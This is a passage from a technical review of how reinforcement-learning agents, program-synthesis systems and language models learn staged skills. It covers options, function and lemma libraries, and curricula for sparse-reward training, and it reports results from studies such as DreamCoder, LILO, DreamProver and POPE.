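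These totals do not show whether the options helped the agent find rewards or learn from them. Nachum and colleagues tried to separate those effects in 2019. In their four tasks, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, push a small block to a target, or push the small block through a maze. The upper level of the hierarchical agent set a new goal for the lower level every ten steps.

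The researchers varied this interval separately for learning and for collecting experience. For learning, any interval longer than one step worked about equally well. For collecting experience, longer intervals tended to help in three of the four tasks, although the agent made some progress even with a new goal at every step.

As the section on exploration theory described, most of the hierarchy's benefit came from the experience it collected. An ordinary "shadow" agent that shared this experience did about as well on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the corridor task, though the shared experience made up only 30% of its training data. Summing rewards over several steps was not enough by itself, since an ordinary agent that summed them without the shared experience made almost no progress.

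Nachum and colleagues also built two simpler explorers without a hierarchy:

- Explore & Exploit trains one agent to earn the task reward and another to reach randomly chosen positions. Every few steps it picks one of them to act, choosing the first 80% of the time.
- Switching Ensemble trains five agents on the task reward and picks one at random every few steps.

Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agent on three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell short in the block maze, and Switching Ensemble in the task with the obstructing block. Both worked much better when an agent kept control for several steps than when control could change at every step. Committing to a direction for a while seems to have mattered more than having one policy command another.

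This result has limits for staged problems. Switching Ensemble learns only from the task reward, so its five agents would learn nothing if that reward stayed at zero. Explore & Exploit depends on coordinates that the researchers chose as suitable goals. Nachum and colleagues did not test whether skills transfer to new tasks, and they say that sparser rewards may call for other methods. A 2008 study in small grids also found that the main benefit of options was exploration, but only with options that its designers had tailored to the task.

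Wayfarer's tests mostly agree with the 2019 findings. One version used options only for exploration, occasionally following a random option and otherwise choosing among single actions. It was competitive with the full agent on the hardest games to explore, as Nachum and colleagues' results would suggest. Like the shadow agent, Wayfarer's main network learns the values of single actions from experience that options produced.

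Across all ten games, however, the exploration-only version did worse than the full agent. Part of that gap arose because this version also explored by making random choices at a set rate, while the full agent adds learned noise to its value estimates. When both versions used random choices, learning the value of each option seemed to improve the combined score only slightly. With three runs per game, this small improvement is weak evidence for a benefit beyond exploration. Lintunen and Machado also did not compare Wayfarer with anything like Explore & Exploit, so their results do not show whether a simpler explorer could have matched it.

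### Skills that ignore irrelevant details

Bagaria and colleagues compare options with a simpler explorer, an ordinary agent that receives a novelty bonus. That bonus fades, and their method, published in September 2026, addresses this by turning a new event into a lasting skill.

When a state's novelty is more than one standard deviation above the running average, the agent compares that state with the most familiar ones nearby in the same attempt to find which features caused the difference in novelty. In simple environments, it replaces one feature at a time with its value in a familiar state, and counts that feature as a cause if the novelty drops sharply. In Montezuma's Revenge, where features interact, the agent estimates how much each feature adds to the novelty, averaged over every order in which the features could be added.

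The agent then builds a test that checks only the relevant features, and trains an option with a reward for passing it. Later, it uses the option to return to a situation where the test is passed, and explores from there. The option's reward does not depend on how often the agent has passed the test, so the reward remains after the novelty has gone.

Ignoring the other features can greatly reduce the number of skills an agent needs. If ten irrelevant details can each take two values, one event has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, and an agent that requires an exact match could need a skill for each. In Montezuma's Revenge, one of the learned tests checked only whether the player was in a certain part of the screen, and it worked in several rooms with different layouts and enemies. Other tests were much narrower, such as one for picking up a key with exactly one life left.

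The researchers tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge and two grid tasks. In one grid, the agent has to find a key and unlock a door. In the other, it drives a taxi to a passenger and then to a destination. Both grids give a reward only at the end, so fetching the key or the passenger earns nothing by itself. Over five runs each, abstract subgoals gave the best final performance on all three tasks.

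The agent with only a novelty bonus did better than one with no bonus, but not as well as the agent with options. This is evidence against extending Nachum and colleagues' finding to all simpler exploration methods. An agent that built its options from whole screens beat the novelty-bonus agent in the key task but did worse in the other two. Whether options helped therefore depended on their level of detail.

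Novelty is the signal for each new skill, but the agent does not learn all of its features itself. In Montezuma's Revenge, a model pretrained on other images divides the screen into objects. The agent's options again form only one level.

### Skills that call other skills

*Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model* (Piriyakulkij, Lehrach et al., 2026) presents AgentOWL, whose options can call options learned earlier. Each new option gives the agent another choice, which can slow learning, as happened in the lock with useless options. AgentOWL therefore learns a model of what each option does and tests short plans in it before acting.

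The agent receives a list of goals, each with its own reward. In the Atari games, each goal is to touch a particular object, and the researchers ordered the goals by difficulty. Suppose the next goal is to touch the key. If none of the agent's options reaches it, a language model picks an earlier goal that might help, such as reaching a nearby ladder. The agent then adds a provisional option for getting from the ladder to the key. Its world model includes this option before the agent has learned to perform it, so the agent can plan to reach the key in two steps. The agent follows such plans at first, then gradually relies more on what it learns from real attempts. RARL also plans with optimistic predictions about skills it has yet to learn, but this agent can add new ways to divide a task into steps.

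An option can be hard to learn while the lower-level options it uses are still changing. AgentOWL discards any attempt that used a lower-level option that had too little training and a low success rate. Kim and Suzuki's check on intermediate results served the same purpose.

Piriyakulkij and colleagues count a goal as mastered when the agent reaches it in at least half of its last 100 attempts. These are the averages over three runs for 18 goals in Montezuma's Revenge, after five million steps:

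| Method | Order of goals | Goals mastered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate ordinary agent for each goal | By difficulty | 13 |
| One ordinary agent for all goals | By difficulty | 13 |
| Options that can call earlier options, without a world model | By difficulty | 13 |
| AgentOWL | By difficulty | 18 |
| AgentOWL | Random | 16.7 |
| AgentOWL | Chosen by a language model | 16.3 |

The third row is the most informative about staged learning. Those agents could build new skills from earlier ones and had the same goals and rewards as AgentOWL, but they mastered no more goals than agents without options. All the methods started with value estimates that rose as the player approached the goal object, so these estimates do not explain AgentOWL's advantage, which came from its model and the proposed subgoals. Without the proposals, AgentOWL mastered fewer goals or needed more data.

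In another experiment, the researchers reset all the options to random behaviour, kept the learned model, and trained the agent only to reach the key. The model directed practice towards options for objects on the route to the key, which improved greatly, while options for objects elsewhere did not. The model supplied the order of the steps, but each step still had its own reward for touching the right object.

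The resulting skills could also combine in new ways. In a simulated robot-arm task, AgentOWL learned one option for lifting a red block and another for placing it on a green one. It then succeeded in all 100 attempts with an arrangement of blocks it had not trained on, while an ordinary agent succeeded in 73.

AgentOWL has at least two levels of skill, because the option for reaching the key calls options for reaching other objects. The robot task allows three, since building a tower can use stacking, which can use lifting. These hierarchies are deeper than those of any other system in this section, but every goal on the list earns a reward as soon as the agent reaches it. Piriyakulkij and colleagues acknowledge that AgentOWL can fail at a hard goal if it hasn't first learned the goals it depends on. Trying the goals in random order works fairly well because the agent can return to a goal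 after failing, but the list still contains all the useful intermediate goals. The researchers wrote the list for the Atari games, and a language model wrote it for the robot.

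## Program-writing systems that build a library of functions

AgentOWL's options can call options it learned earlier, much as one function in a program calls another. Some program-writing systems similarly keep a library of functions and build new functions out of old ones. In a typical task, the system gets a few inputs with their correct outputs and has to find a program that turns each input into its output. For example, [7 2 3] might have to become [4 3 8], and [3 8] become [9 4]. One solution adds 1 to every number and reverses the list. A program that only reverses the list gets no partial credit, so the reward is sparse.

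The simplest search tries every possible program, shortest first. Each extra symbol multiplies the number of programs by the number of symbols available, so the search grows exponentially with program length. *AbstractBeam* (Zenkner, Dierkes and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that goes through a list, doubles the even numbers and drops the odd ones. If the program is eight symbols long and there are nine functions and constants to choose from, there are 9^8 candidates, or about 43 million. Adding a library function that loops through a whole list shortens the program to five symbols. There are then ten symbols to choose from, but only 10^5 = 100,000 candidates.

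### DreamCoder's cycle

The best-known system of this kind is DreamCoder, which Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, developed from two earlier ones. The first was Dechter and colleagues' 2013 system, which alternated between searching for programs and extracting their common parts. The second, EC2, added a neural network in 2018 to guide the search. DreamCoder starts with some basic functions and usually 100 to 200 tasks, then repeats three steps:

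1. Search: For each task in a random batch, DreamCoder tries programs in order of how promising the network considers them, until time runs out. It keeps up to five solutions per task.
2. Extraction: It looks for functions that would make its solutions shorter to write, and adds them to the library.
3. Training: It trains the network to predict which program solves a given task. The training data include the tasks it has solved and "dreams", which are new tasks it makes by running random programs built from the library.

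Extraction is difficult because common parts are often hidden. One program might double every number in a list and another might subtract 1 from every number. The two have few meaningful pieces in common when written with basic functions. DreamCoder therefore searches about 10^14 equivalent ways to write such a program, which it stores in a graph with about a million nodes. Some versions of both programs contain map, a function that applies an operation to each item in a list.

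The library makes programs shorter, while the network narrows the choices worth trying at each point, for instance by learning never to add zero. Each also improves the other, since a better library produces more realistic dreams for training the network, and a better network solves more tasks from which to extract functions.

### From finding a maximum to sorting a list

Ellis and colleagues tested DreamCoder in eight domains, including list processing, text editing, drawing, building towers from blocks and finding physical laws. They compared it with simpler versions in six of these, and it always did at least as well as the best alternative. In drawing and tower building, it learned to solve nearly all the test tasks, while versions without the library or without the network never solved more than 60%.

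One of DreamCoder's list tasks was sorting. After six rounds, it found a sorting program in less than ten minutes of search. The program calls a learned function that finds the nth largest number in a list, and that function calls two other learned functions, one that finds the maximum and one that filters a list. Written with only basic functions, the program contains 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. A shorter sorting program might take less time to find, but the estimate shows how much the library extended what the search could find.

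Across domains, systems with deeper libraries solved more tasks, with a correlation of 0.79. The correlation does not show that depth caused the success, because a system that solves more tasks has more material for building a deep library.

In the physics test, DreamCoder had to find equations for 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical data. It first learned vector operations, such as inner products, then used them to build more specialised concepts, including a general form for inverse-square laws that covers both gravity and electric force. It solved 84% of the problems on average, against 81% for EC2, so its better method of extraction made little difference here.

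That method mattered more when DreamCoder started with only the basic functions of the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, plus a way of writing recursive functions. It solved all 20 introductory programming tasks in about five days on 64 processors. It first invented fold, which combines the items of a list into one result, and then unfold, which builds a list. It defined all its other recursive functions in terms of these two. EC2 built a larger library of less general functions and could not solve the harder tasks.

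### When a function is worth keeping

DreamCoder adds a function if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total. Suppose a concept takes six symbols to write out. A library entry costs those six symbols once, and each use of it then costs one more:

| Uses in solutions so far | Symbols without the entry | Symbols with the entry | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | Reject |
| 1 | 6 | 7 | Reject |
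| 2 | 12 | 8 | Keep |
| 3 | 18 | 9 | Keep |

In general, a concept that is s symbols long and used n times is worth keeping if s + n is less than s × n. Shorter concepts need more uses, and a two-symbol concept needs at least three. DreamCoder's actual score uses probabilities instead of symbol counts and also penalises the size and number of library functions. *ReLay* (2026) applies the same principle to analog circuit design. Its system scores each pattern by the number of tokens it saves, and later rounds build on the patterns it keeps.

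This rule depends only on solutions the system already has. A concept that will become useful only after two more discoveries has no uses yet, so the system discards it or never considers it. A learner could instead choose functions for tasks it expects to meet, and *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) tests whether people do this, as a later section describes.

### Why the easy tasks matter

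A library learner can still reach such concepts if easier tasks make each one useful as soon as it appears. Suppose a language has ten symbols, and three functions build on one another. Function A takes six symbols. B also takes six, including two calls to A, and C takes six, including two calls to B. Written out in full, B has 4 + 2 × 6 = 16 symbols and C has 4 + 2 × 16 = 36. The table shows how many programs an unguided search has to consider, if there are enough tasks of each kind to justify keeping the function:

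| Tasks available | Approximate number of programs |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 10^6 + 11^6 + 12^6 = 5.8 million |
| B and C | 10^16 |
| A and C | 11^16 = 4.6 × 10^16 |
| C only | 10^36 |

Removing either kind of easier task makes the search more than a billion times as long. Compression does not prevent this, because the system must find the 16-symbol program for a task that needs B before it can extract A. A appears twice in that program, so storing it as a separate entry reduces the total from 16 symbols to 12.

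Ellis and colleagues require a graded set of tasks, which should include problems that very small programs can solve as well as harder ones. The same functions should be useful throughout the set. For example, easy list problems would not prepare DreamCoder for hard problems about graphs. Zenkner and colleagues also note that a system must solve enough tasks in the first round, or it will have no repeated parts to extract.

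Ellis and colleagues do not report an experiment without the easy tasks, so their results do not measure how much DreamCoder depends on those tasks. The closest evidence is in *LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023), which tested how many drawing tasks a search could solve with different sets of functions. The search solved 0.9% with only the basic functions and 30.6% with the library DreamCoder had learned. If DreamCoder had started with only the tasks it could not solve at first, it would have had no solutions to compress.

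The choice of tasks can also exaggerate the benefits of a library. Zenkner and colleagues point out that DreamCoder's list tasks include groups that differ only in one number, such as adding 1 or adding 2 to every item, which makes common functions easy to find. They added a library to the existing system LambdaBeam and tested it on handwritten list tasks that don't include such groups. The share of tasks solved rose from 50.2% to 53.6% on one half of the tasks and from 36.0% to 39.6% on the other. The gains were statistically significant but small, and disappeared on computer-generated tasks that needed different functions.

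### Replacing the first discoveries with a language model

DreamCoder needs more than two months of processor time to learn a single domain. According to Grand and colleagues, much of this time goes to discovering basic functions that human programmers already know. Their system, LILO, starts instead with a language model that reads a description of each task and writes candidate programs. An ordinary search then looks for solutions the model missed. A fast compression program called Stitch extracts common functions, and a language model gives each one a name and a description. One round of program-writing by the language model costs about as much as 48 processor-hours of DreamCoder's search.

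Some of the text-editing tasks treat vowels differently from other letters, and a function that recognises vowels has to list all five. A search without prior knowledge would face 26^5 combinations, or about 12 million. The language model has already learned the vowels from human text, so LILO can extract the function from its solutions, define a consonant as any letter that is not a vowel, and build a function for replacing consonants on top of that. Once LILO has the vowel function, finding the later ones takes only a short search.

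Grand and colleagues tested several versions of the system on text editing, questions about simple scenes, and drawing. These are the average percentages of test tasks solved over three runs:

| System | Text editing | Scenes | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder, also given the task descriptions | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model without a library | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search without a library | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
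| Language model with a library but no search | 62.9 | 88.0 | 21.0 |
| LILO (language model, search and library) | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |

LILO had the highest average in every domain, but most of its advantage over DreamCoder in text editing came from the language model. Adding the library to the language model and search raised the average by less than one percentage point in two domains and by 11 points in drawing. The drawing results varied so much between runs that three runs are weak evidence for a gain of that size.

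Without the ordinary search, the language model did no better with a library than without one, and in text editing it did considerably worse. The names were part of the reason, since the model's score in text editing fell further, to 53.2%, when the functions had only numbers, such as "fn_42". Language models have learned to use familiar functions with meaningful names, so a new function can be harder for them to use than the longer code it replaces.

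Ordinary search benefited much more. Without the language model, a search with LILO's finished library solved 64.3% of the text-editing tasks, compared with 22.0% with the basic functions. In drawing, the share solved rose from 0.9% to 41.1%. These results are good evidence that a library can shorten a search, but a language model may already have most of the useful functions. *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025) also cites a 2024 study by Li and Ellis in which a language model that was trained further and sampled repeatedly beat LILO.

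### Libraries that nobody reused

Later systems use the language model for every step, including writing the library. LEGO-Prover stores lemmas, small proved results that can help prove larger ones, and verifies them with the proof checker Isabelle. TroVE stores Python functions for solving mathematics problems. Both were reported to be more accurate than similar systems without a library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) checked in *Library Learning Doesn't* whether reusing the stored lemmas and functions was the reason.

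LEGO-Prover learned over 20,000 lemmas. It consulted only 1,233 of them in its final, successful attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. On a test of 3,201 questions, TroVE finished with 15 learned functions, not counting import statements. It successfully reused two of them, a perfect-square test and a prime test, a total of three times.

The researchers then disabled reuse. TroVE's accuracy improved in three of the four subjects they tested, and LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer problem, although its test covered just 12. The researchers suggest that the original gains came from making several attempts, correcting mistakes and choosing the most common answer. They also caution that the mathematics problems may offer few chances for reuse, because the problems vary widely and Python's standard libraries already cover most of what they have in common.

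A language model might still benefit from old lemmas by adapting them. In a second audit, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) measured how much of each lemma reappeared in a proof, allowing for small changes. LEGO-Prover did adapt lemmas for single problems, but the lemmas it had retrieved were no more likely to reappear in two different solutions than lemmas it had never retrieved.

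The second audit also found that each LEGO-Prover attempt used 6 to 14 times as much computation as an attempt by a simpler method without a library. With GPT-4o and an equal number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3% of a sample of problems and the simpler method solved 23.1%. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved only 23.8%, and its lead over the simpler method was well within the variation between runs.

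Sesterhenn and colleagues found the same for TroVE. In the original comparison, TroVE solved 20% of a set of mathematics problems and the version without a library solved 12%. When both could make 15 calls to the language model per problem, the version without a library solved 24%. TroVE solved 25% after the researchers corrected an error in how it chose its answers, and the remaining difference was not significant.

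### Lemmas that later proofs did use

The audits show that two systems failed to build useful libraries, but a more recent one has done better. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applies DreamCoder's cycle to formal proofs. Si, who worked on both audits, also worked on DreamProver. The system starts with an empty library and about 100 training theorems, and a language model tries to prove each theorem using the lemmas learned so far. If the model fails, it divides the theorem into smaller ones and tries to prove those. DreamProver then groups similar results, asks the model for a more general lemma that covers each group, and keeps the lemmas it can prove. It runs this cycle for five rounds.

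On average across three fields of mathematics, DreamProver used 58% of its learned lemmas on new problems, and they contributed to 71% of the theorems it proved. The researchers also removed parts of the system and counted how many of 154 inequality problems it still solved:

| Version | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 104 |
| One round of learning instead of five | 76 |
| One round, without grouping similar results | 53 |
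| No library | 55 |
| Retrieval from a library similar to LEGO-Prover's | 61 |

This is the best evidence so far that a language model can benefit from a library it has learned. The gain from repeated rounds also matters for staged concepts, because a single round mostly produced low-level lemmas that were hard to reuse. At test time, DreamProver used about half as many tokens per problem as Hilbert, the best previous system, not counting the computation used to learn the library. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026), a critical review of such evaluations, warns that results for a mature library do not show whether building one is worthwhile for a small number of tasks.

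DreamProver also did well in plane geometry, which the standard library of formal mathematics covers poorly. It solved 14 to 16 of 29 competition problems, depending on the language model, while the same models alone solved zero to three. Part of this gain may come from its procedure for dividing problems into steps, which the models alone did not use.

DreamProver gets intermediate signals in two ways. It can prove some training theorems from the start, and when one is too hard, the language model proposes smaller theorems that the proof checker can verify separately. The lemmas it learns are also typically well-known results, so many of them were probably in the language model's training data. *VeriBase* (2026) extends the approach to libraries of theorems for checking software.

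### The cost of a large library

A library can also become too large, which is the utility problem from the first section. Steven Minton studied this problem in a program that learned rules for planning. He calculated each rule's value as the average time it saved multiplied by how often it applied, minus the average time spent checking whether it applied. The compression rule leaves out the time spent checking.

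In the earlier example with even numbers, adding 24 functions the task does not need raises the number of symbols from 10 to 34. The search then has 34^5, or about 45 million, candidates, so the looping function no longer helps. A network that recognises irrelevant functions can delay this. In Zenkner and colleagues' experiment with computer-generated tasks, the library did not reduce the number of tasks solved, but it raised the average solution time from 1.4 to 3.6 seconds.

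The same thing happened when Zhang and colleagues stopped grouping similar lemmas. The library grew so large that DreamProver had trouble finding useful lemmas, and it solved two fewer problems than with no library.

Current AI agents often use "skills", which are folders of instructions and sometimes code for a type of task. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of language model and agent software on 87 tasks. Skills written by people raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, and small, focused sets worked better than exhaustive ones. The paper also tested three of these agents with skills they had written themselves. These lowered the success rate by 8 to 12 percentage points, while human-written skills raised it by 18 to 25 points for the same agents. Sometimes the agents never found the skills they had written, sometimes the skills were wrong,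 and writing them took effort away from the task.

Self-written skills might still help over a longer period, because these agents wrote them for one task at a time. *FinSkillBench* (2026) also found that such skills usually did not help with financial tasks, but notes that they might become useful if agents could keep, test and correct them over many tasks. However, a larger collection can be harder to use. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026), success rates fell when agents had to find relevant skills in a large collection instead of receiving a suitable set.

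Newer systems therefore delete skills as well as add them. *SELM* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tracks how useful each skill has been and removes those that do not help. DreamProver keeps fewer than 100 lemmas by dropping the least used when the library is full. This limits the computation needed to search the library, but the system can delete a lemma before finding the others that would make it useful.

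## Language models trained on problems they never solve

The theorem-proving and coding systems in the previous section stored new functions in a library and left the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now common for mathematics and programming, the model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the correct solutions more likely. A solution may need many steps that build on one another, but the reward comes only at the end, for a correct final answer. A solution that goes wrong in its last step therefore gets no more reward than one that goes wrong in its first.

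### Why a group of failures changes nothing

Most current methods have no separate network for estimating the value of an attempt, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues found in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026). They compare attempts at the same problem with one another instead. GRPO, a widely used method of this kind, repeats four steps:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at a problem, often eight or 16.
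2. Each attempt earns 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 1/8, so the success has an advantage of 7/8 and each failure has an advantage of −1/8. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. The same happens when all eight succeed. A value network would not help for long on a problem the model always fails, because it would soon learn to predict zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run on a task far beyond the model, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

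If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of K attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K:

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Groups of 8 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.000008% | 0.00006% |

The last row is the example from the first section, with four concepts that each have one chance in 100. Only about one in 12.5 million groups of eight would change the model.

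A problem that a model seems never to solve may be one that it solves rarely. If 128 attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, because a model with that rate would fail all 128 attempts 5% of the time. It would also succeed at least once in about 17% of groups of eight attempts, which is often enough for training.

### Easier graphs that started the learning

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, call the halt in training the zero-reward barrier. They studied it with a task of adjustable difficulty. The model reads a list of the connections in a star-shaped network, whose branches spread out from a centre, and has to write the path from the centre to the end of one branch. In the hard version, the network has ten branches and each path has ten nodes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with 1.5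 billion weights, never found a correct path in the hard version during ordinary training.

Three methods intended for sparse rewards failed too:

- VinePPO scores each step of a solution separately. It has the model finish the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after, then compares the success rates. When every attempt fails, both rates are zero, so the step scores are zero as well.
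- Rewarding Progress scores steps in a similar way, but a second model, the prover, finishes the solutions. Prakash and Buvanesh tried provers that could solve about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. About half of the step scores or more were then non-zero, yet the trained model still solved nothing and often filled its answers with repeated characters.
- Best-of-N fine-tuning rewards the model when at least one of several attempts succeeds, to encourage varied attempts. When failure is almost certain, the method pushes so strongly against failed attempts that training becomes unstable.

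All of these methods worked on graphs with three branches and paths of three nodes, which the untrained model already solved about 20% of the time. The failure of Rewarding Progress is the most surprising, because that method did provide an intermediate signal. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model being trained, so a step that helped a prover did not necessarily help the model.

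Changing the training data worked where changing the algorithm had not. The researchers mixed the hard graphs with an equal number of easier ones and used ordinary training:

| Easier graphs in the mixture | What the model learned from them | Did it learn the hard graphs? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 branches, paths of 5 nodes | A search that also works on larger graphs | Yes |
| 2 branches, paths of 5 nodes | To try only two branches | No |
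| 5 branches, paths of 2 nodes | To look up the answer directly in the list | No |
| All three kinds | A search that also works on larger graphs | Yes |

In the two failed mixtures, the average reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. Including every available size worked, and it didn't require knowing which size was useful.

Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the five-by-five graphs teach skills such as following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next, and that the model can then search among those skills instead of among individual words. They did not test this explanation directly, but a prover trained only on five-by-five graphs solved 65% of the hard graphs, which supports it. The hard graphs require more repetitions of a procedure the model can learn on smaller graphs, not a further concept. The experiment therefore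 shows clearly that easier tasks can get a model past the barrier, but it provides less evidence about concepts that build on one another.

### Easy mathematics problems that got in the way

Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) found in *POPE* that adding easy problems to the training made learning worse. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with four billion weights, on 256 mathematics problems, each of which it had failed in all 128 attempts. In some runs they added easy problems, which the model solved about 30% of the time before this training. For the hard problems used in training, the table gives pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 does. The last column is for AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students. "Guidance" is a remedy described below.

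| Training problems | Hard problems, pass@1 | Hard problems, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 48.1% |
| Hard | 13.6% | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 57.2% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 61.9% |
| Hard with guidance | 15.5% | 42.5% | 53.1% |
| Hard with guidance and 256 easy | 14.3% | 38.9% | 58.8% |
| Hard with guidance and 1,000 easy | 14.0% | 36.4% | 62.0% |

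Training on easy problems improved the competition score but slowed progress on the hard problems. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which reinforcement learning tends to keep improving on problems where it already finds reward while progress on the others stalls.

This is partly because a problem changes the model only if its group of attempts contains both successes and failures. At a success rate of 30%, about 94% of groups of eight contain both, compared with fewer than 5% at 0.6%. Easy problems therefore supply about 95% of the useful groups in the equal mixture, and about 99% when there are 1,000 easy problems.

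This can do harm because problems share weights. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that a language model uses the same weights for every problem, so improving on some can make it worse at others. Making one approach more likely makes its alternatives less likely. If a hard problem needs one of those alternatives, its success rate falls, it produces even fewer mixed groups, and the easy problems dominate training still more.

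Dilution may account for part of the loss, since only about a fifth of the problems in the larger mixture are hard. A smaller experiment suggests that it is not the whole cause. Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem and one easy problem, whose wording was either very similar to the hard problem's or very different. The two easy problems had similar success rates at the start, and the hard problem made up the same share of training in both cases. The dissimilar problem delayed learning of the hard one much more than the similar one did. It is unclear whether a similar problem helps, because the paper describes its effect both as a slight speed-up and as a delay.

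Standard ways of encouraging exploration did not help with the hard problems either. Rewarding the model for less predictable wording made its output increasingly random but did not make more problems solvable. Training it directly to succeed at least once in k attempts gave worse results as k increased, because this method also needs some successful attempts to learn from.

### Why easier problems helped in one case and not the other

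Easy problems can start learning that has stalled, but they can also slow learning that is already under way. The graph-solving model learned nothing without easier examples, so there was no progress for them to disrupt. The mathematics model, however, could already learn from the hard problems alone. Although Qu and colleagues had selected these problems for 128 failures in 128 attempts, the untrained model solved 0.57% of attempts when they tested it again. At that rate, eight attempts at each of the 256 problems would give about 12 successes, or somewhat fewer under the tighter length limit used in training.

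The experiments also differ in how much the easy and hard problems have in common. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* while keeping difficulty about the same. They used puzzles based on the game Manufactoria, in which a program must accept or reject robots according to the coloured tapes they carry. The program can only remove a colour from the front of a tape or add one to the end. In the target puzzles, it must accept tapes that contain a given sequence of colours. After basic training, one model practised matching other colour patterns, and another practised treating the colours as binary digits and comparing numbers. The first went on to solve nearly all the target puzzles, while the second's success rate stayed low. The successful model learned in three stages, but each stage had its own reward.

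A shared procedure is still not enough if the gap in difficulty is too wide. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) showed this with multiplication in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, using the same 1.5-billion-weight model as Prakash and Buvanesh. The model was right over 90% of the time within 100 steps when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but scored zero for all 1,000 steps when trained only on five-digit numbers. When training included every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths in order and made some progress even on nine. With only three, six and nine digits, it made no progress on nine, and progressed on six only after a long delay.

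Their mathematical analysis explains why. Suppose a model gets each step right half the time and every step must be right. It solves a five-step problem 3% of the time, a 15-step problem about once in 33,000 attempts, and a 45-step problem about once in 35 trillion. If practice on five-step problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it solves 15-step problems 21% of the time and can start learning from those. If 15-step problems then raise its accuracy to 98%, it solves 45-step problems 40% of the time. The model has to start solving problems of the next length before it masters the current one, because it learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves. In Huang and colleagues' model, longer problems also make each step harder, which widens the gaps in success rate between lengths.

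Whether a problem is easy depends on the model. A four-billion-weight model that Huang and colleagues tested could learn six-digit multiplication directly. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) gives similar evidence for programming. Training on medium-difficulty problems led to the best results on medium and hard tests, while training only on hard problems was slow because rewards were rare.

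A shared procedure and a manageable gap partly explain why easier examples worked for the graph-solving model. The model's small size does not explain it, since the same model failed at multiplication when the gap was wide. None of these experiments varied the starting success rate, the procedure and the gap together, so they do not show how much each contributed.

### Starting from part of a solution

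Qu and colleagues' remedy, POPE, uses solutions written by people. For each hard problem, it finds the shortest opening of the solution from which the model, before this training, can finish correctly at least once. If no opening works, it uses a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model then trains on equal numbers of problems with and without these openings. When a problem includes an opening, the model is also instructed to continue from where the text stops. Salimans and Chen's agent also began partway through a human demonstration, but its starting point gradually moved back toward the beginning, while POPE's stays fixed.

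When the model trained only on hard problems, guidance raised pass@1 from 13.6% to 15.5% and pass@16 from 32.9% to 42.5%. When the training mixture also included 1,000 easy problems, guidance raised pass@1 from 2.2% to 14.0%. For single attempts, guidance therefore helped mainly by preventing most of the drop that easy problems caused.

The improvement carried over to problems without the opening, even though training never taught the model to write one. Qu and colleagues think this happens because language models often go back over earlier steps while solving a problem, so a model that starts in the middle also practises from points near the beginning. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rework anything in the given opening. It then solved more of the problems with an opening but fewer of those without one.

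A model trained to imitate the human solutions in full solved only 2.0% of the hard problems, compared with 13.6% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The human solutions are shorter than a model's own reasoning and written in a different style, and imitating them disrupted the way the model normally works.

*Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used human solutions only as hints for producing the model's own. The model saw the first 80% of each solution and then had to solve the problem from the beginning. With 64 attempts per problem in each condition, it solved 5.85% of 4,428 competition problems only with hints and 3.61% only without them. Luck probably explains some of both figures, and the overall share solved rose only from 68.6% without hints to 70.8% with them.

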